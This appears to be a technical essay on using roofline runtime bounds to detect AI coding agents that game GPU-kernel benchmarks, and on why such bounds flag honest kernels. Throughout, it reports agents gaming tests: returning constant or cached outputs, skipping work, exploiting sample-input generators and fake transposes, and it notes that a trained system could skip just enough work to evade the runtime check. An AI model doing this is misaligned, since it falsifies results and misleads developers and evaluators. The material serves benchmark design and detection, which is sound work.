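A bound based on native FP32 or FP64 units would flag three of these legitimate kernels. The fourth, which has TF32-like accuracy, would pass only because of the 10% margin. The FP16 bound would flag none of them, because even the one that needs the least computation uses three INT8 products. At twice the FP16 rate, these take at least 1.5 times as long as one FP16 product.

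Emulation may soon be common in human-written code. NVIDIA's Bayraktar (2025) announced in a talk that the company's libraries would at first use emulation only on request, and later by default. The PyTorch reference program, which calls cuBLAS for its matrix products, could then run faster than a bound based on native FP32.

A separate bound for emulated FP64 would be hard to calculate in advance. cuBLAS examines the input values to decide how many bits it needs, so the amount of work depends on the data as well as on the size of the matrices. *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation*, an Argonne National Laboratory research project, cites speedups of up to 13.2 times for FP64 products and aims to find out when the overhead of emulation becomes prohibitive.

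### Separate tests for time and accuracy

The flag depends only on runtime, so very different programs can get the same result. A kernel that multiplies the two 4096 × 4096 matrices in 0.13 ms could be an FP8 kernel that does all the work at 70% of peak FP8 throughput, starting from inputs it has already converted, or an FP16 kernel that runs at full speed but skips 29% of the work. The FP16 bound flags both. The benchmark's rules, not the runtime, determine whether the FP8 kernel is acceptable.

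Among the 259 precision downgrades, the same bound would miss every kernel that computed entirely in FP16 or BF16. A bound based on native FP32 would catch the fastest of these, but it would also flag BF16x9, which is as accurate as FP32.

Banning low-precision instructions from FP32 tasks would cause the same problem, since an emulated product uses almost nothing else. A benchmark that needs FP32 accuracy should test the accuracy of the output instead. For matrix products, Bayraktar and colleagues compare both emulated and native FP32 with an FP64 result, and they generate matrices with a chosen average condition number so that the tests include heavy cancellation. Lu and colleagues use random inputs of both signs and widely varying sizes. FP16's rounding errors are about 8,000 times as large as FP32's, so on inputs like these a simple FP16 kernel should fail a test that BF16x9 passes.

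If a benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance, the accuracy test also determines which bound is safe. An 8-bit format passes for the positive matrices in the example at a tolerance of 0.01, so the bound should be 0.092 ms instead of the FP16 figure.

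## Other honest programs that run faster than the bound

An honest program can run faster than the bound even when the bound assumes the right number format. The bound also depends on an operation count, a clock speed and the assumption that all data starts in main memory. If any of these is wrong for a particular program or machine, the check may flag honest code as cheating.

### Methods that need fewer operations

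The count of 2*N*³ FLOPs for multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices describes the usual method, and other methods need fewer. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found one that starts by cutting each matrix into four blocks. The usual method then takes eight products of blocks, two for each block of the output. For example, the top right block is

*C*<sub>12</sub> = *A*<sub>11</sub>*B*<sub>12</sub> + *A*<sub>12</sub>*B*<sub>22</sub>

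Strassen's method gets the same block from two other products:

*C*<sub>12</sub> = *A*<sub>11</sub>(*B*<sub>12</sub> − *B*<sub>22</sub>) + (*A*<sub>11</sub> + *A*<sub>12</sub>)*B*<sub>22</sub>

The two *A*<sub>11</sub>*B*<sub>22</sub> terms cancel. Each of these products also contributes to another output block, and this sharing reduces the total from eight products to seven. The method needs more additions, but adding two large blocks takes far fewer operations than multiplying them. A program can split each of the seven products in the same way, and each level of splitting removes another eighth of the remaining multiplications.

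For the product of two 4096 × 4096 matrices, one step of Strassen's algorithm lowers the FP16 minimum from 0.183 to 0.160 ms. The check flags anything under 0.165 ms, but a Strassen kernel would have difficulty running that fast. One step includes 18 block additions. If each ran as a separate kernel that reads two blocks and writes one, the additions would move about 0.9 billion bytes and take 0.27 ms, more than ten times the time saved. To get under 0.165 ms, a Strassen kernel would have to do most of the additions on the chip.

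Winograd convolution saves more. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, over an image and adds up the products at each position. In one dimension, with three weights *g* and a row of inputs *d*, two neighbouring outputs are

*y*<sub>0</sub> = *d*<sub>0</sub>*g*<sub>0</sub> + *d*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>*g*<sub>2</sub>

*y*<sub>1</sub> = *d*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>0</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>*g*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>3</sub>*g*<sub>2</sub>

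This takes six multiplications. Winograd's method takes four:

*m*<sub>1</sub> = (*d*<sub>0</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>)*g*<sub>0</sub>

*m*<sub>2</sub> = (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>)(*g*<sub>0</sub> + *g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub>) ÷ 2

*m*<sub>3</sub> = (*d*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)(*g*<sub>0</sub> − *g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub>) ÷ 2

*m*<sub>4</sub> = (*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>3</sub>)*g*<sub>2</sub>

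The outputs are then *y*<sub>0</sub> = *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> + *m*<sub>3</sub> and *y*<sub>1</sub> = *m*<sub>2</sub> − *m*<sub>3</sub> − *m*<sub>4</sub>. The program calculates the sums of weights once per filter and reuses them across the image. In two dimensions the savings multiply, so a 2 × 2 tile of outputs from a 3 × 3 filter takes 16 multiplications instead of 36, or 2.25 times fewer.

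A program can also save work by changing the order in which it carries out a chain of multiplications. Suppose *A* is 1000 × 10, *B* is 10 × 1000 and *C* is 1000 × 10. Calculating (*AB*)*C* takes 20 million multiplications, but *A*(*BC*) takes only 200,000. Huang and colleagues tried all five orders for a chain of four arrays in the attention layer of DeepSeek's language models. Working from left to right needed 2.04 times as many FLOPs as the best order, and the worst order needed 22 times as many.

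How often such methods cause false flags depends on the kernel's efficiency. If a method needs a share *r* of the operations counted in the bound, and the kernel reaches a share *p* of the peak rate, its runtime is *r* ÷ *p* times the bound. The check flags the kernel if *p* > *r* ÷ 0.9. The table applies to a compute-bound task in the same format as the bound, and leaves out the time taken by the extra additions.

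| Method | Share of counted operations | Flagged above this share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen, one step | 88% | 97% |
| Strassen, two steps | 77% | 85% |
| Strassen, three steps | 67% | 74% |
| Reordered DeepSeek chain | 49% | 54% |
| Winograd, 2 × 2 tiles | 44% | 49% |

The FP16 bound somewhat reduces the risk of falsely flagging an honest program, since a Winograd kernel that uses TF32 would have to exceed 99% of its peak before the check flagged it. The 59 problems that Hari and colleagues selected also leave out older image-processing tasks, where 3 × 3 filters are most common.

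Outside matrix arithmetic, the choice of algorithm can matter much more. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 722 kernels for CPUs and GPUs. When one language model was run repeatedly on the same task, its programs used four different algorithms, and their speedups ranged from 0.51 to 100. An operation count for one of those algorithms would be little use for bounding the runtime of the others.

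The bound for Huawei's chip holds only for programs that do at least as many operations as Gao and colleagues counted. A different algorithm may do fewer and so run faster than the bound, although Gao and colleagues write that no real implementation can violate it.

One remedy is to base the bound on the known method that needs the fewest operations. This works well for chains of products, because a tool can try every order automatically. It works less well for convolutions, where lowering the bound by a factor of 2.25 would avoid flagging Winograd kernels but would also let a perfectly efficient kernel that uses the direct method skip 55% of its work undetected. It seems better to keep the usual operation count for convolutions and have a reviewer check any flagged kernel for a known fast algorithm.

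The memory time is safer because any algorithm has to read every input number that affects the output and write every output number. In the matrix example, moving the data takes at least 0.060 ms. A runtime between 0.060 and 0.165 ms is too short for the usual method in FP16, but a runtime below 0.060 ms is too short for any method that starts with its inputs in main memory. A benchmark could record which of the two limits a program beat, so reviewers know how strong the evidence is.

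### Shortcuts that depend on the values

The memory time still includes reading every input number, but some tasks don't need them all. An honest program searching for the first match in a list stops when it finds one, so if the match is a tenth of the way through, the program may read only a tenth of the data.

Agents also gamed a task of this kind in HPCAgent-Bench. They could read a program that generated sample inputs and always placed the only match within one particular stretch of the list. Twelve final answers searched that stretch first. Budanaz and colleagues caught them with a hidden generator that put another match earlier in the list. Unlike stopping early, which is correct for every input, this shortcut relied on where the sample generator placed the match.

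Zeros are a more common source of honest shortcuts. In a lower triangular matrix, every number above the diagonal is zero, so multiplying two such matrices needs only about *N*³ ÷ 3 FLOPs, a sixth of the usual count. For *N* = 4096, the arithmetic takes 0.031 ms in FP16. Reading the lower halves of both inputs and writing the full output takes longer, at 0.040 ms, so that is the real minimum. A bound calculated from the matrices' dimensions alone would be 0.183 ms, so the check would flag an honest kernel that took four times the real minimum. None of Hari and colleagues' problems multiplies triangular matrices, but KernelBench has such tasks.

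Attention in a language model has a similar structure when each word may relate only to earlier words. Nearly half of the scores are then unnecessary. A compute-bound limit that counts all of them is almost twice as high as it should be, so the check would flag honest kernels that run above about 56% of peak. It would flag a kernel as efficient as FlashAttention-4, which reaches 71%.

SOLAR can't detect zeros by itself, but Huang and colleagues let the translated program specify what share of an array is zero, and SOLAR lowers its counts to match. Hari and colleagues didn't model zeros, on the grounds that KernelBench fills its arrays with random numbers.

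### A task whose answer is always zero

KernelBench's Level 2 Problem 80 shows how completely the required work can disappear. The reference program has four steps:

1. Multiply the input by a weight matrix.
2. Keep only the largest number in each row of the result.
3. Subtract the row's mean.
4. Apply GELU, a function commonly used between the layers of a neural network.

After the second step, each row has only one number, which is its own mean. If a row of the product is 3, 7 and 5, the second step leaves 7, and the third step calculates 7 − 7 = 0. GELU of zero is zero, so the output is zero for any ordinary input, and a kernel can write zeros without multiplying anything.

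Suppose the input has 1,024 rows of 8,192 numbers and the weight matrix is 8,192 × 8,192. The product takes 1.374 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, the same as in the earlier matrix example, so the FP16 bound is again 0.183 ms. A kernel that only writes 1,024 zeros could finish in a few microseconds, far less than the bound.

This kernel is arguably a valid simplification. It gives the right answer for any input and weights, and compilers routinely remove calculations that can't affect the result. GPT-5.5's ReLU program, by contrast, gave wrong answers when Zhang and colleagues gave it negative numbers. On this view, the kernel did all the required work, and the bound is wrong because it includes an unnecessary matrix product.

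The argument for calling it gaming is that Problem 80 was meant to elicit a fast matrix product joined to three smaller steps. A kernel that writes zeros is no evidence that a system can produce one, but its speedup would count toward the benchmark's average like any other.

Hari and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut is arguably valid, but say it isn't the implementation the task was meant to elicit. Language models often found it, so the researchers excluded the problem from their study, along with Problem 24, whose specification also allowed an unintended shortcut. This was sensible because the fault was in the task, and flagging the kernels would have penalised systems for using a shortcut that the trivial specification allowed.

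### Repairing the tasks

METR had already removed many such tasks in 2025. It looked for outputs that were close to zero, barely changed between random inputs, or were too uniform along one dimension of the array. Some tasks applied a function outside its useful range. An example is relu(*x* − 2), which returns zero for every *x* below 2.

Other tasks became predictable because their inputs were large. The mean of a million random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 typically differs from its expected value by 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.01, a program can pass by returning the expected value without reading the numbers. METR fixed some of these tasks by randomising the spread of the inputs, and others by varying the network's weights. It also warned that some of the remaining tasks were probably still flawed.

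In KernelBench v0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab preferred to repair the tasks that METR removed, which it counts as 43 instead of 45. It replaced a task only if it saw no way to fix it, and it kept unusual operations that reflect real use, such as the drastic reductions of data in classification.

Many of the repairs were to short sequences whose steps cancelled each other out. One averaged everything into a single number and then applied a softmax, so the output was always 1. Others enlarged an image and then shrank it, or normalised the same data twice. The lab reordered steps and restored missing ones. It also changed recurrent networks, which carry information from one call to the next, so that they receive this information as an input and can't store it between calls.

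These repairs missed some flaws, such as the all-positive inputs in the ReLU task. As a further safeguard before releasing SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues ran an AI optimiser on every candidate problem and dropped those where it could gain speed by exploiting the specification. Their harness also rejects an all-zero output unless the reference output is trivial.

Faulty tasks can greatly inflate an average speedup. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposal for specifying what kernels must compute, Sakana AI's later study initially found an overall speedup of 3.13x on 200 KernelBench tasks. Without the faulty tasks, the speedup was 1.49x.

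### Data that is already in the cache

The bound assumes that a kernel fetches its inputs from main memory. But a harness runs a kernel many times to time it, and if it uses the same arrays each time, some of the data may still be in the GPU's cache from the previous run. The kernel then does all the required arithmetic but moves less data to or from main memory than the bound assumes.

Suppose a ReLU kernel processes a 2048 × 2048 matrix of 4-byte numbers. It reads and writes 33.6 million bytes in total, which takes at least 10 microseconds if the data moves through an H100's main memory. But the H100's cache holds about 50 million bytes, enough for both the input and the output. Since the cache is faster than main memory, a good kernel could finish in less than 9 microseconds, and the check would flag it.

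This problem mostly affects small tasks. If the cache saves a kernel up to 50 million bytes of traffic, it can cut the traffic by more than 10% only when the total is below 500 million bytes, which take 0.15 ms to move. The enlarged ReLU task in KernelBench moves 12.9 billion bytes, so the cache could save at most about 0.4%. The original version took 0.013 ms. Main memory can deliver no more than 44 million bytes in that time, so the task's data could well have fitted in the cache. A compute-bound kernel gains nothing from the cache, because moving data doesn't set its minimum time.

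Lin and colleagues prevent the problem by writing zeros to a 256 MB block of memory before every timed run, which pushes the old data out of the cache. They also give the kernel copies of its inputs at new addresses. Gao and colleagues clear the cache between runs too, and Budanaz and colleagues switch between several sets of inputs.

Clearing the cache makes the measurement consistent with the bound, but doesn't always reflect real use. In a neural network, a kernel's input is often already in the cache because the previous kernel has just written it there. To measure kernels under these conditions, a benchmark could leave the cache uncleared and subtract its capacity from the byte count used in the bound.

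### Clock speeds and timing errors

A GPU varies its clock speed with its workload, power use and temperature. Hari and colleagues scale the peak FLOP rate by the clock speed that NVIDIA's management tool reports, or use a default of 1500 MHz. If a bound relies on that default while an H100 actually runs at its maximum of 1980 MHz, the compute time is too high by

1980 ÷ 1500 = 1.32

or 32%. With the 10% margin, the check would then flag any honest compute-bound kernel above 84% of the real peak. A memory-bound task would be unaffected.

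The simplest remedy is to lock the GPU's clock speed. Hari and colleagues did this for all their experiments, and Lin and colleagues did it on a B200, at 1500 MHz. A locked GPU may still slow down if it gets too hot or draws too much power, but this only makes runtimes longer and can't cause a false flag. Gao and colleagues instead run a heavy matrix calculation first, which brings the chip to its highest sustained clock speed. If a harness can't lock the clock, it should calculate the bound from the chip's maximum clock speed, though it will then miss more cheating.

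The timer can also be wrong without any cheating. The CPU launches a kernel without waiting for the GPU to finish. If a timer stops after the launch, or measures only one stream, it records too short a time. METR discarded 17 solutions that used CUDA streams because it couldn't time them reliably. Some may have been honest attempts to run independent steps in parallel.

Random errors shrink when a harness averages many runs. Lin and colleagues use three trials of 50 timed runs, each after ten warm-up runs. But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every run the same way.

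Innocent timing errors can be large. *Where Did My Microseconds Go?* (Arellano) describes one at the GPU software company Wafer, where the harness compiled each new kernel just before timing it. Compilation took about 30 seconds, during which the operating system moved the harness to another processor core. That core's cache didn't yet hold the data needed for launching kernels, so one kernel appeared to take 23.64 microseconds instead of 18.45. Ten warm-up runs removed the error, as did keeping the harness on one core.

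This error made the kernel look slower, so it couldn't have caused a false flag. But at 28%, it was nearly three times the margin that Hari and colleagues allow. An error of the same size in the other direction would put an honest kernel running close to the bound well below the threshold.

### Mistakes in the bound

Sometimes the bound is too high because it counts too many FLOPs or bytes. For example, the usual rule that a kernel reads each input number once is wrong for a kernel that looks up a few rows in a large table, as language models do when they convert words into lists of numbers. Suppose the table has 128,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, at 2 bytes each, and the kernel looks up 512 rows. Reading the whole table would take 0.131 ms on a B200, which moves 8 trillion bytes per second. Reading and writing only the 512 rows takes about 0.001 ms. A bound that includes the whole table is therefore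 125 times too high, and the check will flag even a very slow kernel.

A single correct, properly timed program that runs faster than a bound refutes it. Once a flagged kernel has passed a review of its output and timing, the reviewer can use a profiler to measure the bytes it moved and compare that number with the one used to calculate the bound. In the lookup example, the profiler would show about 8 million bytes, while the bound was based on more than a billion, so the reviewer would know to correct the bound's byte count.

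Testing several input sizes also helps distinguish a wrong bound from gaming. The honest lookup kernel takes longer as it looks up more rows, while a program that returns a stored answer may take about the same time for every size. The sizes have to be large enough that launch time doesn't hide the difference.

Once a reviewer has found the mistake, the benchmark's maintainers can recalculate the bounds of other tasks that contain the same operation. The number of submissions to review can be small. In HPCAgent-Bench, a roofline limit and several other checks together flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions (about 0.5%) for manual inspection.

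## How the check performed in NVIDIA's 2026 study

Hari and colleagues tested the runtime flag on kernels that AI agents wrote for 59 KernelBench problems. The flag, which used the bound as a threshold, rarely fired. A language model that read the code found far more gaming. The researchers gave this model the report behind the bound as a description of the required work.

### Agents and problems

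The researchers profiled five language models and picked the KernelBench tasks that matched the models' main operations: 31 single operations, 20 short sequences and 8 whole networks. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 wrote the kernels, mostly between December 2025 and February 2026. GPT-5.2 was the strongest GPT model available then, but all three are older than the GPT-5.5 that Zhang and colleagues tested.

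Each agent had 40 attempts per problem. In each attempt the model edited its code, and the system then compiled the kernel, compared its output with PyTorch's and timed it with Nsight Compute on an H100 with a locked clock. Each model worked in four set-ups:

- a plain loop, in which the model writes ordinary CUDA code, sees the results and tries again
- the same loop with µCUTLASS, the researchers' compact language for describing kernels
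- a guided agent, which uses the bound to decide what to try next
- a guided agent with µCUTLASS

A guided agent proposes changes that address the bottleneck and ranks them by expected gain and risk. It gives more weight to gain when its fastest kernel is far from the bound. With GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, a separate program led the model through these steps in five rounds, each with two ideas and four attempts per idea. GPT-5.2 got the method as instructions in its prompt.

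With 59 problems and 40 attempts each, one model in one set-up could make 2,360 attempts, and the twelve combinations together 28,320.

### Three detectors

The researchers ran three detectors after the agents had finished. The runtime flag marked attempts more than 10% below the FP16 bound.

Another detector looked for programs made only of library calls. Nsight Compute logs the name of every kernel that runs on the GPU, and kernels from PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries have recognisable names, often starting with a prefix such as "cublas". If every name in the log matched a known library, the agent had written no kernel of its own. A program with even one custom kernel would pass, however much of the work the libraries did.

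The third detector was a language model that reviewed the generated code together with the reference program, performance data and the report on which the bound was based. It assigned one of three labels: no issues, minor issues or gaming.

Minor issues were small bugs that hardly affected the speed. For example, a kernel might leave out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, or assume that its input is stored in one unbroken stretch of memory. Hari and colleagues accepted these attempts because the agents never saw the reviewer's comments and so had no chance to fix the bugs.

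The gaming label covered kernels that returned constant or stored outputs, skipped steps, computed only part of the output, or replaced a complicated function with a straight line fitted to the test inputs.

The reviewer also counted "fake transposes" as gaming. Transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns, and a program normally does this by moving the numbers in memory. It can instead leave them in place and change only the description of how to read them, which takes almost no time. Hari and colleagues acknowledge that this can be acceptable if the next program can read the data in that form, so some of their gaming labels depend on a strict reading of the task.

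### The bound as a description of the work

To calculate a bound, someone has to write down what the task requires. The sample report for the 4096 × 4096 matrix product lists the FLOPs, the data the kernel must read and write, and the bottleneck.

A reviewer can compare these figures with the code. A loop that covers half the rows does half the FLOPs, and a kernel that never reads the second matrix can't be computing the product. Unlike the runtime flag, this comparison doesn't depend on how fast the kernel runs, so it can expose one that skips half its work and still takes ten times as long as the bound.

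Other studies gave their reviewers different information. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) used a prompt that listed known kinds of gaming, plus a label for unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues supplied the reference program, the kernel and its measured speed and memory use. A report of the required work might better expose unfamiliar cheats, because it is based on the task rather than on past exploits.

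However, the report may add little, because the reference program already defines the task and a capable model could work out most of the report from it. Hari and colleagues say only that the report could "potentially" reduce loopholes, and they did not compare the reviewer's labels with and without it.

Because the bound and the review also rely on the same report, a single mistake can affect both. If the report leaves out an operation, the bound may be too low and the reviewer may miss a kernel that skips it. If the report includes unnecessary work, the reviewer may object to an honest shortcut. For the KernelBench problem whose answer is always zero, a report would list a large matrix product, and a reviewer that relied on it would probably reject a kernel that correctly writes zeros.

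### What the detectors removed

The runtime flag showed up most clearly among guided GPT-5-mini agents, which produced a few implausibly fast attempts. Hari and colleagues conclude that most cheating kernels did not run faster than the theoretical limit.

The reported categories can't show how many cheats only the runtime flag would have caught. An attempt could trigger several detectors, but the researchers give a rule for only one combination: an attempt flagged as both gaming and library-only counts as library-only. They don't say how they classified an attempt that the reviewer and the runtime flag both caught.

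According to the study, the three detectors together removed between 7 and 314 attempts for each combination of set-up and model, or 0.3% to 13% of the maximum of 2,360. These figures are approximate at best, because another table in the study lists 345 library-only attempts for a single set-up. In SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues rejected a similar share of submissions, 14.5%. The share would have been about 8% if they had allowed precision downgrades, as Hari and colleagues do.

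Even a modest number of gaming attempts can badly distort the results. GPT-5.2 with µCUTLASS in the plain loop had 306 exclusions and an average speedup of 2.85× after filtering. Without the language-model reviewer, the average would have been 5.34×, a difference Hari and colleagues attribute largely to gaming exploits.

The distortion is this large because one successful exploit in 40 attempts can determine a problem's result. The average is a geometric mean, so raising it from 2.85 to 5.34 would have required gaming kernels about 12 times as fast as the best accepted ones if they had determined the result on a quarter of the problems, or 3.5 times as fast if they had determined it on half.

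Gaming also distorts comparisons between agents. For the guided GPT-5.2 agent with µCUTLASS, leaving out the reviewer raises the speedup from 2.79 to 3.57. In the unfiltered results, the plain loop looks about 50% better than the guided agent, but in the filtered results the two are almost equal. A developer who trusted the unfiltered results would choose the plain loop because it was better at gaming.

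### Valid programs made of library calls

Counting library-only programs greatly raised the average speedup of the weakest model, GPT-5-mini. With µCUTLASS in the plain loop, its average was 1.27 after filtering, but 2.28 if library-only programs counted. Many of its fastest solutions combined PyTorch operations efficiently without writing a new kernel.

Hari and colleagues describe these library-only programs as functionally valid but excluded them because the study was meant to measure how well agents write kernels. Someone who only wants a faster program could reasonably prefer the higher figure, which includes them. That figure may include some gaming, though, because library-only attempts that also gamed the test fall into the same category.

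Agents made library-only attempts mainly on complicated tasks. All eight of the whole-network problems had at least one, compared with about three quarters of the short sequences and just over a third of the single operations. The researchers suspect that weaker models fall back on library calls after failing to write correct custom code.

Counting both kinds of exclusion together can be misleading about gaming. Hari and colleagues compare 306 exclusions for GPT-5.2 with 113 for GPT-5-mini in the plain loop without µCUTLASS to show that stronger models game more. But 113 is also the number of library-only attempts they list for that GPT-5-mini agent, and the reviewer labelled only 9 of its attempts as gaming. The GPT-5.2 agent also used µCUTLASS, so the two agents differ in more than the model.

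The reviewer's categories support the claim better. The reviewer found between 104 and 139 constant or stored outputs in each GPT-5.2 set-up, and few from the weaker models. The researchers attribute the difference to the sophisticated reasoning needed to construct such an output and get it past the correctness test.

### Exploits that carry over to later attempts

Once an agent had gamed a problem, its later attempts tended to keep the exploit. Hari and colleagues called attempts that kept it "inherited gaming", to distinguish them from the attempt that introduced it. Inherited gaming was more common with stronger models.

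The number of gaming attempts is therefore a poor measure of how often agents discovered an exploit. If an agent found one on its fifth attempt and kept using it to the end, the reviewer would label 36 attempts as gaming. All 306 exclusions could have come from as few as eight problems.

Checks that run during the search could prevent much of this waste. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a later study of kernel-writing agents, marks any candidate that fails its checks as invalid, so it can never become the best attempt at a task. Hari and colleagues suggest also telling agents why an attempt failed. This would let the agents repair minor bugs, but an agent with dozens of attempts left could also use the feedback to find an exploit that the detectors miss.

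### Instructions not to cheat

Hari and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy by repeating the GPT-5-mini experiments with added instructions telling the agents to avoid gaming and library-only solutions. The table gives the number of attempts in each category.

| GPT-5-mini set-up | Library-only, original prompt | Library-only, with instructions | Gaming, original prompt | Gaming, with instructions |
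|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 113 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Plain loop with µCUTLASS | 345 | 51 | 50 | 95 |
| Guided | 15 | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Guided with µCUTLASS | 63 | 26 | 35 | 19 |
| Total | 536 | 95 | 97 | 126 |

Library-only attempts fell by 82%, but gaming rose by 30%. The rule against library-only programs is easy to follow because it is clear whether the model has written a kernel. It is much less obvious whether an approximation or a rearranged calculation counts as gaming.

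The instructions may not have caused the increase in gaming. Because exploits carry over, two more gamed problems could account for the whole rise from 50 to 95. The tie-breaking rule may also have hidden some gaming in the original run, since an attempt that returned a constant using only library functions counted as library-only, while one that did the same with a small kernel of its own in the second run counted as gaming. Still, the experiment shows that these instructions were not a reliable substitute for detection.

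Instructions worked much better in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 60 coding tasks with tests that no correct program could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Adding one sentence that told the model not to write special cases for the tests reduced the cheats from 22 to 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is newer than GPT-5-mini, and the sentence named the exact trick Claude had been using, but a short instruction can't name every way to game a kernel benchmark.

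Instructions against gaming take almost no effort to add, so it makes sense to use them alongside other checks. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) added such rules to every agent's prompt after some early runs reported speedups above 1,000. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* also includes them but relies on automatic checks for enforcement.

### Whether guidance reduces gaming

Hari and colleagues report only 3 to 35 exclusions for agents that a separate program guided through each step. They suggest that this structure discourages agents from discovering shortcuts.

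The range seems to count only gaming, because the two guided GPT-5-mini agents made 3 and 35 gaming attempts in the original run. The corresponding plain loops made 9 and 50. In the run with added instructions, agents that used µCUTLASS again gamed less with guidance (19 attempts versus 95), but those that didn't use it gamed more (11 versus 1). Gaming was therefore lower with guidance in three of the four comparisons, and the exception involves small numbers.

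The range does not cover GPT-5.2, which got its guidance in the prompt. All its set-ups produced more than a hundred constant or stored outputs. It also produced 44 fake transposes with guidance and µCUTLASS, but none with guidance alone. The researchers say µCUTLASS makes it easier to manipulate how a program reads stored data.

Guidance in a prompt may be less effective than a program that enforces each step, or a stronger model may find exploits either way. The reported gaming counts can't separate these explanations because the model and the form of guidance changed together.

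### How reliable the labels are

Most of the gaming results depend on a single language-model reviewer. The study doesn't name the model or compare its labels with independent human labels. The filtered speedups are too low if the reviewer rejected legitimate kernels, and too high if it missed gaming.

Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to examine 453 kernels that were faster than PyTorch and had passed the stricter input tests. GPT-5.5 flagged 40 and Claude flagged 14, but only 6 kernels were on both lists. After a manual review, the researchers decided that 2 of those 6 were legitimate.

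The two legitimate kernels had loops of fixed length, 64 steps in one and 128 in the other, which matched the sizes in the task. Both reviewers objected that the kernels would fail on larger sizes, but programmers routinely fix loop lengths to make a kernel faster. A report of the required work might have prevented this mistake by showing that 64 steps covered the whole task. Reviewers would probably agree more often on blatant cases, such as constant outputs, but the stricter tests had already removed many of those.

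Hari and colleagues also used their reviewer to filter the kernels that Sakana AI had published. For each problem, they started with the fastest correct kernel and moved to the next fastest whenever the reviewer rejected one. The reviewer examined 450 candidates and accepted one for 52 of the 57 problems, so it rejected nearly nine in ten. That rate is plausible given the known faults in Sakana's results, but an overly strict reviewer could also have produced it. The accepted kernels had an average speedup of 1.13.

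The study gives no false-positive rate for the runtime flag either. The flag fired so rarely that people could have checked every flagged kernel, much as Budanaz and colleagues sent their 54 flagged submissions for manual inspection. People would also have needed to check a random sample of accepted kernels to find out what the detectors missed. Having the reviewer label that sample twice, once with the report and once without, could have shown whether the report helps.

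All the results come from one model of GPU, made by NVIDIA, where all five authors work. They were also evaluating their own language and guidance method. The filtering lowered their agents' reported speedups, so they are less likely to have chosen it to flatter their results. But their comparison with Sakana AI also depends on the reviewer's judgement.

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, by a separate team (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues), describes a similar combination of checks for AMD GPU kernels. The system, KernelGuard, protected three live competitions using expert-written rules, a conservative minimum runtime and a language-model judge. When the judge flags an exploit with high confidence, KernelGuard turns the finding into a fixed rule that takes little compute to apply to later submissions.

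Over 32 days, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) before KernelGuard to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards. This comparison doesn't show how much the minimum runtime contributed to the drop, and the mix of participants may have changed during the competitions.

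## Cheating that stays slower than the bound

The check can detect skipped work only if the program runs faster than the bound, and most generated kernels are far slower. A kernel with efficiency *e* has to skip more than 1 − 0.9*e* of its work to be flagged, so a slow kernel can skip most of its work and still have a plausible runtime.

### How much work current kernels could skip

Hari and colleagues report each agent's average speedup over PyTorch. Kernels running exactly at the FP16 bound would have been 7.46 times as fast as PyTorch on average, so dividing an agent's average speedup by 7.46 gives a rough value of its efficiency, *e*.

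| Kernels | Average speedup | *e* | Could skip without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain loop | 0.40 | 0.05 | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini, guided with µCUTLASS | 1.56 | 0.21 | 81% |
| GPT-5, guided with µCUTLASS | 2.07 | 0.28 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2, plain loop with µCUTLASS | 2.85 | 0.38 | 66% |
| Fastest accepted kernel for each problem, from any agent | 3.91 | 0.52 | 53% |

These figures are averages, and the limit is much stricter for the best individual kernels. A kernel within 25% of the bound can skip only 28% of its work. But by skipping as much as the last column allows, any of these agents could have reported an average speedup of up to 8.3 without being flagged. That is more than twice what the best accepted kernels achieved. An AI system trained with the flag as a penalty could learn to limit how much work its kernels skip so that their runtimes stay above the bound.

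Some benchmarks measure efficiency directly. *KernelBench-Hard* (Arledge, 2026) is a set of difficult kernel problems for coding agents, built on KernelBench. It scores kernels against each GPU's hardware limit instead of PyTorch's runtime, according to the developer's funding request on Manifund, *KernelBench: An Independent Benchmark for AI-Automated GPU Kernel Engineering*. A kernel that reaches 25% of that limit could skip up to 77.5% of its work without being flagged.

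### Which exploits the flag can detect

How much time a program actually saves depends on what it leaves out.

| Exploit | Can the flag detect it? |
|---|---|
| Skipping or replaying the whole computation | Often |
| Computing only part of the output | If the skipped share is above the limit |
| Leaving out a small step, such as adding a bias | Rarely |
| Code that works only for the tested inputs | Only if it is very fast |
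| Library calls presented as a new kernel | No |

A program that skips the whole computation is the easiest to detect. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 simply returned zeros on the KernelBench problem whose answer is always zero, and that its program ran 34 times as fast as PyTorch, which took 0.386 ms. The program therefore took about 0.011 ms. With the matrix dimensions assumed earlier, the FP16 bound on their H200 at full clock speed is 0.139 ms, about twelve times as long, so the flag would detect this shortcut whether or not it is legitimate.

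Replaying stored outputs can be just as easy to spot. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* describes agents working on one layer of a DeepSeek model with a test harness that reused the same input arrays. The agents stored each output under the identity of its input and returned it on later calls, sometimes producing reported speedups above 1,000x. The study's final kernel for this task, which performed the computation, was 93 times as fast as PyTorch.

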